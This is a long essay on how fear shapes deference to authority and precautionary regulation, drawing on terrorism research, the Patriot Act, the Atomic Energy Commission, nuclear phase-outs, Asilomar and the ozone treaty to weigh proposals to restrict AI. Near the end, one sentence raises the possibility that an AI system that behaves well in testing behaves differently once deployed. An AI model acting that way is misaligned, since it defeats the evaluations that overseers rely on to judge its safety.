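President George W. Bush's approval rating jumped from 51% to 90% within two weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and took about two years to fall back. Political scientists call such a jump a rally-round-the-flag effect. The 2001 case is so famous that it can mislead people about what normally happens.

Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined 326 studies of more than 400,000 people. The average correlation between terrorism and rallying to the government was 0.09, so terrorism accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people in how much they rallied. The correlation with conservative attitudes, which included support for tough security policies, was 0.13. Studies of Bush after September 2001 produced much of the rally effect. Results elsewhere were mixed. Trust in most French institutions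 rose after the 2015 attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, while Russians' trust in the police and courts fell after the 2011 bombing of a Moscow airport. People may blame a government for failing to protect them as readily as they rally to it.

Researchers disagree about whose attitudes threat is most likely to change. Vanderbilt University's *Terrorist warnings affect political attitudes, says Vanderbilt researcher* (2009) describes experiments in which threat made people who already valued conformity and authority more likely to express intolerance and favour harsh punishment. Threat also made participants see the incumbent party's candidate as stronger and more charismatic in the 2004 presidential election and California's 2006 race for governor. Both incumbents were Republicans, so this result could partly reflect a move to the right rather than deference to whoever holds office.

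In two national surveys, Hetherington and Suhay (2011), in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans’ Support for the War on Terror*, found that people who scored high on authoritarianism favoured restrictive policies whether or not they felt threatened. Those who scored lower moved towards such policies when they thought terrorism was a serious danger. Surveys like these can't rule out that some people exaggerated the threat to justify views they already held.

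A study of the 2017 Manchester bombing may explain part of the disagreement. According to PsyPost's *New study untangles the links between terrorism threat, authoritarian attitudes*, less authoritarian people changed their attitudes when they felt personally at risk, while more authoritarian people did so when they saw leaders disagreeing. Warnings about AI often create both conditions, because they describe a danger to everyone while experts publicly disagree about its size.

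People also give up other people's rights more readily than their own. In survey experiments on counterterrorism published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Americans supported coercive policies less when they thought of American citizens as the targets and more when the targets were foreigners. Restrictions on foreigners' access to AI may therefore meet little resistance at home, even when officials give few reasons for them.

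### Why temporary powers last

Even if fear fades within months, the powers that people grant because of it may not fade completely. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the public demands action during a crisis and the government takes new powers. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of them but never shrinks to the size it would have been without the crisis. By then, people have grown used to a larger government. Higgs called this a ratchet, after the toothed wheel that turns only one way.

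His argument fits some measures better than others. US federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but was back to about 11% by 1948. Rationing also ended. Employers still withhold income tax from wages, though, as Congress had them start doing in 1943 to help pay for the war.

The USA PATRIOT Act shows in more detail how temporary powers can outlast their expiry dates. Congress passed it six weeks after the September 2001 attacks, with one senator voting against. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire at the end of 2005, so that legislators could reconsider them in calmer times. In 2006 Congress made fourteen permanent. It renewed the other two, along with a related power from 2004, six times between December 2009 and November 2019.

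Section 215 of the Patriot Act let investigators demand business records. The government secretly used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, with approval from a court that met in private and normally heard only the government's side. The public learned of this in 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents. A federal privacy board later reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, and Section 215 lapsed in March 2020 along with two other surveillance powers.

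Expiry dates therefore helped, but they took more than 18 years to end a few powers, and outside exposure of the phone programme did more than the scheduled reviews. Legislators who let a power expire risk being blamed for the next attack, but they seldom face consequences for renewing it, even if most voters have stopped worrying.

AI regulation is too new to fully test the pattern Higgs described. Officials lifted the June 2026 export order against Anthropic after 18 days, but the company's promise to give the government earlier access to future models remained. That is a small example of the pattern, although early access may be a good idea anyway.

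### States of emergency and failing democracies

Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy had, say, a 4% chance of eroding in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would make it 7%, so most emergencies would still end without damage to democracy.

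An emergency may also be a symptom of democratic decline. A leader who wants more power may declare one as an excuse, and riots or a coup attempt can lead to both an emergency and a decline. Lührmann and Rooney's earlier version of the work, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), compared emergencies to a fever, which can be both a sign of illness and a cause of further harm. That version gave the figure as 59% rather than 75%, which is a reason not to rely on the exact number.

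In March 2020, as V-Dem's *Pandemic Backsliding* describes, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let Prime Minister Viktor Orbán rule by decree with no end date and threatened people with prison for some reporting about COVID-19. Parliament withdrew those powers in June, but the government took emergency powers again that November, and again in 2022 because of the war in Ukraine. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid democratic decline from 2010, so the emergency gave a government that was already weakening its opponents another way to do it.

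*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, warns that people often link terrorism to democratic decline without much evidence. It tentatively concludes that terrorism harms democracy most by speeding the growth of the state and making politics more hostile to opposition. Both can happen without a formal emergency, so a legislature that watched only for emergency declarations over AI could miss them.

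### The commission that promoted reactors and policed them

For about two decades, Americans relied on a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, to tell them whether nuclear power was safe. Congress had created the commission in 1946 to control nuclear secrets, and in 1954 gave it the added jobs of encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. The congressional committee that oversaw the commission also strongly favoured nuclear power, so neither body had much reason to look for safety problems.

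In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a study of the worst accident its experts could imagine at a large reactor. They estimated up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage, but stressed that such an accident was extremely unlikely. Companies were reluctant to build reactors if they could be liable for that much harm, and Congress capped their liability the same year.

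The commission asked for an update in 1964 because companies were planning much larger reactors. In the worst case, with nearly every safety barrier failing, the new calculations gave about 45,000 deaths and contamination over an area that might equal Pennsylvania's. The commission told Congress in general terms that damage could exceed the 1957 estimate, but did not publish the study. Congress extended the liability cap in 1965, and the public did not see the figures until the commission released the papers in 1973 under threat of a lawsuit.

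By then, hearings that began in 1972 had damaged the commission's reputation by revealing that some of its safety experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work as its rules assumed. Publishing the worst-case estimate in 1965, with a clear explanation of the odds, would have alarmed some people, but releasing it eight years later alarmed them too and also gave them reason to doubt the commission's other reassurances.

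Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency. Loss of trust in the old commission was one cause, though politicians also wanted to reorganise energy research after the 1973 oil crisis. The new regulator inherited a large study that estimated the odds and effects of reactor accidents. Outside reviewers found that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates, and in January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The new arrangement didn't prevent the accident, but it let outsiders publicly correct an official safety estimate.

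The Super Intelligence Force that President Trump created in October 2026 has a similar conflict. Its leaders are supposed to keep America ahead in AI and also to deal with companies that report incidents late. Officials who believe that a delay would let China take the lead have a reason to accept weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Permanent guardians

Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought nuclear power would need guardians more or less forever. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he wrote that nuclear scientists had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an almost unlimited source of energy, but society would have to maintain watchful, stable institutions for longer than it was used to. Plutonium loses half its radioactivity in about 24,000 years, and no government has lasted a tenth as long. Weinberg noted that nuclear weapons had already led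 to a "military priesthood" that guarded against their accidental use. He imagined a lasting body of experts who would guard reactors and waste in the same way, and he thought the bargain was worth making.

If nobody can erase the knowledge of how to train a dangerous model, a long halt to advanced AI would require people to monitor chips, laboratories and researchers for as long as the danger lasts. These monitors would hold secrets that were unsafe to share with outsiders, and would choose and train their own successors. They might also be the only people able to judge whether the monitoring was still needed.

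Outsiders could sometimes catch Weinberg's guardians in an error, because anyone with a suitable instrument can measure a radiation leak. A guardian who says that an unreleased AI system is too dangerous for anyone else to examine is much harder to contradict.

### Whom people trust with AI

Americans don't look ready to trust anyone blindly with AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the same survey of 5,119 adults, 59% lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Gallup (2026) also found that most Americans had little or no trust in businesses' use of AI.

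Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, distrust of the government on AI fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Some people may have been reacting to a change in policy, but the pattern suggests that many judge a regulator by who runs it. If so, a government warning about a dangerous model could persuade mainly the president's supporters.

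People who distrust the government may still want it to act. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger safety rules, polled 1,007 likely voters. According to AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), 62% preferred safety standards led by the government and 24% preferred standards led by companies. For advanced models, 65% preferred compulsory review and 22% preferred voluntary review. But 69% also supported legal protection for AI company employees who report dangers, with 14% opposed. These voters seem to want government oversight, and also people inside the companies who can report what it misses.

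Support for a ban depended on the alternative. Given a choice between no regulation and a law against building more powerful AI until research proved it safe, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was compulsory safety measures, only 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. A politician who offered frightened voters only a ban or no regulation could therefore win a majority for the ban, even if most of them would prefer safety measures.

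Fear and demand for regulation go together. In a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 83% of people who expected AI's effect to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This doesn't show that fear caused the demand, and people can want more regulation without wanting a leader whom nobody can check.

In three experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed 10,800 people news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. The experiments did not measure willingness to grant emergency powers, so the evidence that fear of AI produces deference still comes mainly from studies of disease and terrorism. Those threats had already killed large numbers of people, and a danger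 that lies mostly in the future may move opinion less.

### Companies and experts as authorities

A company that describes its product as dangerous and itself as unusually careful asks customers and officials to trust its account of both the danger and its own conduct. It promotes a technology while vouching for its safety, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

OpenAI's record shows how unreliable such assurances can be when outsiders can't check them. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later it broke up the team doing that research, and Fortune reported that the company had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power. Departing employees had also signed agreements not to criticise the company, under threat of losing shares they had earned. OpenAI dropped that threat in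 2024 after journalists exposed it. Other companies may keep their promises better, but customers can't easily tell if employees aren't free to speak.

Deferring to independent experts avoids some of these conflicts, but people must still choose which experts to trust. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute had AI specialists debate the risk for months with superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that the debate barely narrowed.

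Some of their shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. The specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI did reach it, so both groups underestimated progress, though the specialists were closer. That is a reason to give the specialists more weight on how fast AI improves, but it is weak evidence about extinction, because nobody has a record of predicting it.

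### Distrust can be deadly too

Refusing to believe any authority is also dangerous. The health research group KFF and the Peterson Center on Healthcare estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 COVID-19 deaths among American adults between June 2021 and March 2022. Many of the people who went without a vaccine distrusted the authorities, though not all did.

Around 2000, South African President Thabo Mbeki doubted the established science that HIV causes AIDS, and many of his officials deferred to him. His government held back HIV drugs, and Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths. Patients and doctors in the Treatment Action Campaign accepted the science and took the evidence to court. In 2002, the Constitutional Court ordered the government to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies.

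Few of the people who benefited from that ruling could have judged the drug trials themselves. They relied on doctors whose claims other scientists had tested, and on judges who had to hear both sides and publish their reasons. This trust differs from blind trust because someone else can discover that the authority is wrong and do something about it.

An independent inspector's approval can be much more informative than approval from a regulator that also promotes AI. Suppose that 10% of new AI systems are dangerous, and that the regulator declares 99% of the safe systems safe but also 90% of the dangerous ones. After its approval, the chance that a system is dangerous is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.891), or about 9.2%, so the public learns almost nothing from the approval. If an independent inspector approves the same share of safe systems but only 20% of dangerous ones, the chance after approval falls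 to about 2.2%. Someone who distrusts both equally ignores the useful evidence that the inspector provides.

The same reasoning applies to warnings. Suppose 10% of systems are dangerous, and an agency that gains money and powers when people are afraid warns about 90% of the dangerous systems but also 60% of the safe ones. Its warning raises the chance that a system is dangerous only from 10% to about 14%. If it warned about just 5% of the safe systems, the chance would rise to about 67%. Outsiders can estimate these error rates only if the agency publishes specific claims and lets somebody compare them with what happens later. If a single failure would be catastrophic, people couldn't wait for that record to build up and would have to judge the agency by how it handled smaller risks.

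## Which past alarms over technology were justified

Superintelligence has no accident record, but the history of older technologies shows whether some frightening warnings were right and what harm came from acting on them. Critics of technological fear most often cite nuclear power, because there is good evidence that closing reactors has caused deaths.

### Germany's reactors

In March 2011, after an earthquake and tsunami, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans joined protests against nuclear power in the following weeks. By May the German government had already taken eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline, and that month it decided to close the rest by 2022.

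Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what closing the reactors cost. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from the German power system between 2010 and 2017 to predict how much electricity each plant would produce under given conditions. They then ran the model twice, once with the closures and once as if the reactors had stayed open.

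The closures removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, or 38% of what the reactors would have produced. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and most of the rest came from imports and gas. Burning more coal releases more sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and fine particles. Jarvis and colleagues combined the extra pollution with existing estimates of the harm each plant does to people's health, and arrived at about 1,100 extra deaths a year.

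| Effect of the closures | Yearly cost (billions of 2017 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Climate damage | 1.8 |
| Higher costs of producing and importing electricity | 1.6 |
| Lower risk of accidents and less nuclear waste | −0.2 |
| Total (after rounding) | 12.2 |

The total depends heavily on the $7.9 million value that the economists put on a life. With a value of $3 million, it falls to $6.4 billion. In a second estimate, they used readings from pollution monitors near power plants and put the yearly cost of deaths at $4.3 billion, which implies about 540 deaths. The version Jarvis and colleagues published in 2022 gives a total of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The evidence therefore supports a range from several hundred to about 1,100 deaths a year better than it supports the higher figure alone.

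In 2005, a group of UN agencies and the governments of the worst-affected countries estimated that the Chernobyl accident would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people. Estimates that cover all of Europe run to tens of thousands. At 1,100 a year, deaths from Germany's nuclear plant closures would have passed the lower estimate in under four years.

Germany could have saved more lives by closing coal plants before nuclear ones, but most voters didn't want that order. In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that one reason is that people can see a nuclear accident and know which reactor caused it, but it is hard to link anyone's death to a particular coal plant.

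### Dearer electricity in Japan

Japan took its remaining reactors offline after the Fukushima accident and burned more imported fuel, which raised electricity prices by as much as 38% in some regions. Prices rose more in some regions than in others because they had depended on nuclear power to different degrees. In a 2019 paper, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to estimate how prices affected electricity use and, in turn, deaths in 21 large cities. They found that when electricity cost more, people used less of it and more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014. The cities held about 28% of Japan's population, so the national figure was probably higher.

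The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident. An estimated 1,232 people, many of them elderly, died because of the evacuation. Neidell and colleagues counted these as deaths from the accident and concluded that the loss of nuclear power killed more people. But the evacuation was also a response to the danger, and if its deaths are counted that way, responses to the accident caused nearly all the deaths.

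The Fukushima evacuation was defensible because officials ordered it without knowing how much radiation would escape. Keeping undamaged reactors shut for years is easier to criticise, though Japan had good reason to inspect them after a tsunami overwhelmed one plant's defences.

### Did fear stop the building of reactors?

Many critics claim that fear kept the world from building reactors that would have replaced coal. Public opinion did turn against nuclear power after Chernobyl. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy fell from 35% to 22%. In Italy, a 1987 referendum led the country to close its plants and prohibit new ones (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

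Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that the average democracy with a nuclear industry was adding about one reactor a year before Chernobyl. The rate fell immediately after the accident to less than one every two years, and later to about zero.

The fossil-fuel industry may have taken advantage of the fear of nuclear power. A comparison of campaign donations with votes on nuclear bills in the US Congress from 1979 to 2014 found that members who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power after Chernobyl, but had not been before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often after the accident, but did not talk more about other public safety issues. This doesn't prove that money changed votes, because companies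 may have given more to politicians who were already changing their minds. Still, the findings suggest that a more harmful industry can profit from fear of a safer competitor.

American utilities began to retreat from nuclear power long before Chernobyl. By September 1974 they had delayed 57 of the 191 reactors they were building or planning, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine, according to Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the European Environment Agency. Inflation had made it expensive to borrow money for construction, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than experts had expected. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast that the United States would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016. About 500 would have been enough, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't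 Kill Nuclear Power*.

Reactors often took a decade to build, so many that opened in the early 1980s resulted from decisions made before 1975. The American fleet would probably have stopped growing around the time of Chernobyl even without the accident.

Fear can raise construction costs, so cost is not a completely separate explanation. Makarin and colleagues note that regulators often add requirements while a plant is under construction, partly because citizens can still protest after its approval. The estimated cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, whereas Makarin and colleagues put recent Chinese reactors at about $2 billion each. Some of the added requirements answered public alarm and others fixed real faults that earlier accidents had exposed, but nobody has convincingly separated the two.

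Fear therefore explains Germany's decision to close working reactors well, but only partly explains why other reactors were never built. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life through air pollution, but warn against taking the number literally. They also found that democracies built few new reactors and kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors have more accidents, so fear of accidents may have left people living near more dangerous plants.

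### Asilomar

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA. They worried, for example, that a laboratory might put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria that can live in the human gut. The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume.

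The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk. They would do the more worrying experiments only in sealed laboratories, with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and would not yet do the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines.

The scientists then tested whether their fears were right. In work published in 1979, a team put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. By then the NIH had begun to loosen its rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments from them.

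The NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing a laboratory's funding. The field was also small, and its members cared what their colleagues thought of them. Private companies had no legal duty to comply, though most said they would.

Even these mild rules displaced some research. In 1978 several teams were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. A Harvard group needed a laboratory with the strictest containment and had to take its work to Porton Down, a British military research site. The start-up Genentech used synthetic DNA, which the guidelines didn't cover, and won the race.

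The epidemics that Berg and his colleagues feared from recombinant DNA research never came. They had mostly overestimated the danger, but they could not have known that in 1974. The precautions were fairly cheap, and the people who asked for them later helped to remove them.

### The ozone treaty

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed this. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring.

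Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, shortly before researchers announced the measurements that firmly linked the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. The original treaty required developed countries only to halve their CFC use by the end of the century. As the evidence strengthened, governments amended it to require a complete phase-out.

Countries have ended about 99% of their production and use of the gases controlled by the Montreal Protocol. UN scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level by around 2066. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million deaths from skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

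Several features made the Montreal Protocol enforceable. Only a few dozen companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Members could not trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries had little profit to gain by staying out. Richer members paid poorer ones to convert their factories.

Anyone with the right instruments can also detect cheating by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and global emissions fell sharply by 2019.

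### Lasers that blind

By the early 1990s armies could build portable lasers that would permanently blind soldiers from far away. The International Committee of the Red Cross campaigned against them. In 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was offering one for sale at arms fairs. That October, governments agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser system the same month. Nobody has documented widespread use of blinding lasers since.

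The ban on blinding lasers has no inspectors, like the biological weapons treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke. The laser ban has fared better, probably because armies gave up so little. They kept the lasers that measure distances, guide bombs and temporarily dazzle an enemy, and they had other ways of disabling soldiers. Few generals wanted to explain thousands of blind veterans to the public. It is hard to know how many people the ban protected, because armies might have lost interest in these weapons without it.

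### How often alarms are false

These examples can't show how often alarms are right, since people remember the dramatic ones. The 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner is one of the few attempts to count how often they are. In 2001 the European Environment Agency had published a volume on warnings that governments had ignored, and its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of governments acting on false alarms. They received no suitable ones, so Hansen and Tickner searched for false alarms themselves.

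The researchers searched the literature for supposed overreactions and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases, most of them from a handful of books and articles by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more on their scale), that the risk did not exist.

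Of 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, only four proved to be false alarms that led to unnecessary regulation. About a third turned out to be real risks, including acid rain, and the evidence on another third was still uncertain. The rest were mostly alarms that led to no regulation, or cases in which critics had considered only part of the risk.

The four false alarms were fears about a corn disease, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and swine flu. The swine flu alarm did the most direct harm. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one of them. It resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to raise the risk of Guillain-Barré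 syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths.

An adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. The advisory committee never properly discussed this, partly because some officials feared distributing the doses would take too long. Stockpiling would have avoided most of the harm while keeping most of the protection.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but their evidence does not fully support this. They found that four of the 88 alarms critics had called false met a strict test for being false. This does not measure the share of all alarms that are false, and an alarm that everyone has forgotten would be unlikely to appear on the list. They also counted uncertain cases against the critics, and some of these may prove to be false alarms as evidence accumulates.

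More importantly, the definition leaves out overreactions to real dangers. Reactors can melt down, so Germany's reactor closures could never count as a false alarm, however many people died from coal smoke. It also leaves out harm that fear causes without government action. In 1998 a small, badly flawed study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. No government restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner classed the case as an unregulated alarm. But many British parents refused the vaccine, and in 2008 health officials declared measles endemic in Britain again.

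### Warnings that people ignored

Ignoring a justified alarm can be much deadlier than heeding a false one. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. Britain regulated the dust in its factories from the 1930s but did not ban the last common type of asbestos until 1999. A Dutch study estimated that the Netherlands would have prevented about 34,000 deaths and illnesses by banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. In 1965 scientists already had good but incomplete evidence that asbestos caused a rare cancer. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure at work still kills more than 200,000 people a year worldwide.

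Doctors knew lead was poisonous long before anyone put it in petrol. An ancient Greek physician wrote that it "makes the mind give way", a phrase Herbert Needleman and David Gee used as the title of their chapter on petrol in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. In 1924 several American workers died while making the lead additive. At a government conference the next year, public health experts warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public. A committee found no good grounds for a ban but called for more research. For about forty years, companies that profited from lead paid for most of that research.

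The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars. Researchers estimated in 2022 that lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points each.

The 1925 committee had no proof of harm to the public, because lead from exhausts had not yet had time to build up in many people. It treated this lack of proof as a reason to continue, and left further research to people who would lose money if they found harm. Because the agency chose these cases as examples of failure, they show how much damage a missed warning can do but not how often people miss one.

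### When a restriction is worth its cost

Both mistakes can kill, so regulators have to decide how likely a danger must be to justify a restriction. Under a simple break-even rule, a restriction is justified when the probability of the harm, multiplied by the loss the restriction would avert, exceeds the loss caused by restricting.

Suppose a new solvent has a 2% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and a ban would cost $600 million. A ban that works perfectly averts an expected loss of $1 billion (0.02 × $50 billion), so it is worth having. It would break even if the chance of damage were 1.2% ($0.6 billion ÷ $50 billion). The answer can change if the ban works badly or does harm of its own.

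| Response | Expected loss averted | Cost, including side effects | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban that works perfectly | $1.0 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Ban that half the users evade | $0.5 billion | $0.6 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Ban that leads to a substitute causing $0.5 billion of harm | $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Monitoring that prevents 60% of the harm | $0.6 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.5 billion |

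A ban can pass the test and still be the wrong choice, because a cheaper measure may do better. The solvent is equally dangerous in all four rows, so arguing only about how dangerous it is doesn't show whether to ban it.

Jarvis and colleagues applied the same rule to Germany. They assumed the closures would cost about $12 billion a year for 21 years, or $250 billion in all, and that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion, the highest estimate they found. The closures would pay for themselves only if Germany had at least a one in three chance of such an accident over those 21 years.

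Germany's real chance of a major nuclear accident was much lower than the break-even chance. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, who analysed past nuclear accidents in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), later estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as bad as Fukushima somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of the world's reactors. If they were no safer than average, its chance over 21 years was at most about 0.4% to 1%. Even at the lowest published cost, €3 billion a year, the break-even chance would be roughly 10%.

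An accident in a densely populated country might cost more than Fukushima did. But if the chance of an accident was 1%, it would have to cost $25 trillion, several times Germany's yearly economic output, to justify closures costing $250 billion.

### Losses that nobody can undo

The simple rule treats a decision as now or never. But when a loss would be permanent and people are still learning about the danger, waiting can be better than either launching or banning. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point in 1974 about building on wild land. A country that preserves a valley can still flood it later, but it cannot restore a valley it has flooded.

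Suppose a new technology has a 95% chance of being safe and bringing a benefit of 100, and a 5% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. A year of research would show whether it is safe, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 90.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never launch | | 0 |
| Launch now, with a permanent loss | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 | 45 |
| Wait a year, then launch only if safe | 0.95 × 90 | 85.5 |
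| Launch now, if people could withdraw the technology after losing only 20 | 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 20 | 94 |

The simple rule favours launching now over a ban because 45 is more than 0. But waiting is worth nearly twice as much when the loss is permanent, and isn't worthwhile when people can reverse the mistake.

Waiting has this advantage only if the research teaches people something. If they knew no more after a year, launching then would be worth 0.95 × 90 − 50, or 35.5, which is 9.5 less than launching now. The delay also has to end, although waiting would still be better than launching now if the chance of a permanent delay were below about 47%. That threshold is high because the permanent loss in the example is ten times as large as the benefit. If the loss were 200, launching now would be worth 85, and even a 1% chance of a permanent delay would make waiting the worse choice.

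The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that some losses were too great for this kind of calculation. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology had given people the power to damage the whole future of humanity, while their ability to predict the results lagged far behind. People don't naturally fear harm to strangers who will live centuries from now, so Jonas thought they had a duty to imagine it. He called this a "heuristics of fear", in which people discover what they value by picturing what could be lost.

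Jonas argued that when forecasts conflict and humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to the bad forecast. He thought people may risk their own lives but have no right to gamble with everyone's, because future people can't consent to the bet and a better life for some of them wouldn't make up for there being no people at all.

The main objection is that people can tell a frightening story about almost anything. If a tiny chance of extinction is enough to forbid a technology, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero, the rule could forbid nearly everything, including things that would prevent extinction. Jonas partly anticipated this by allowing a leader to risk everything to escape a supreme evil, but not to make a tolerable life better. On that view, the case for building superintelligence would be much stronger if humanity needed it to survive other dangers,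 as Bostrom suggests it might, than if it only promised longer and richer lives.

Jonas gives a good reason to investigate a frightening possibility before anyone can prove it, but a weaker reason to choose any particular restriction. His argument can also lead toward autocracy, which he thought might be better than democracy at imposing the sacrifices the future requires. Critics have faulted him for this view ever since.

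### Where the comparisons with AI fail

Jarvis and colleagues could calculate a break-even chance of disaster because nuclear reactors had decades of accident records and they could estimate the cost of a disaster from Fukushima. Nobody has comparable figures for superintelligence, and the worst case could kill everyone. Germany also closed reactors that were already producing electricity, while most proposals for an AI pause would leave existing systems running. The hidden harm of a pause would be the loss of future benefits such as new medicines, which is even harder to count than deaths from coal smoke.

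The biologists behind the Asilomar conference could test their fears on mice in a sealed room, but an AI system that behaves well in a test might behave differently outside it. The biologists mostly depended on one public funder in 1974 and had little money at stake, whereas AI companies answer to investors who have spent enormous sums. Genentech's way around the rules is probably a better guide to how AI companies would behave than the academics' willingness to wait.

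The ozone treaty phased out CFCs, which had substitutes that did nearly the same job, and no country gained military power by cheating. Superintelligence would have no equivalent substitute, and each government that gave it up would fear that a rival was building it. CFCs also leave traces in the air that a station in another country can measure. A secret training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but it leaves nothing that reveals what the computers were calculating. The two cases are most alike in manufacturing, since few companies made CFCs and even fewer make advanced AI chips.

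The ban on blinding lasers covered a narrow weapon that armies could do without. An AI system that could plan campaigns, design weapons and break into enemy networks would be far more valuable to them, and it might also cure diseases. The laser ban is more relevant to bans on particular military uses of AI than to a ban on general capabilities.

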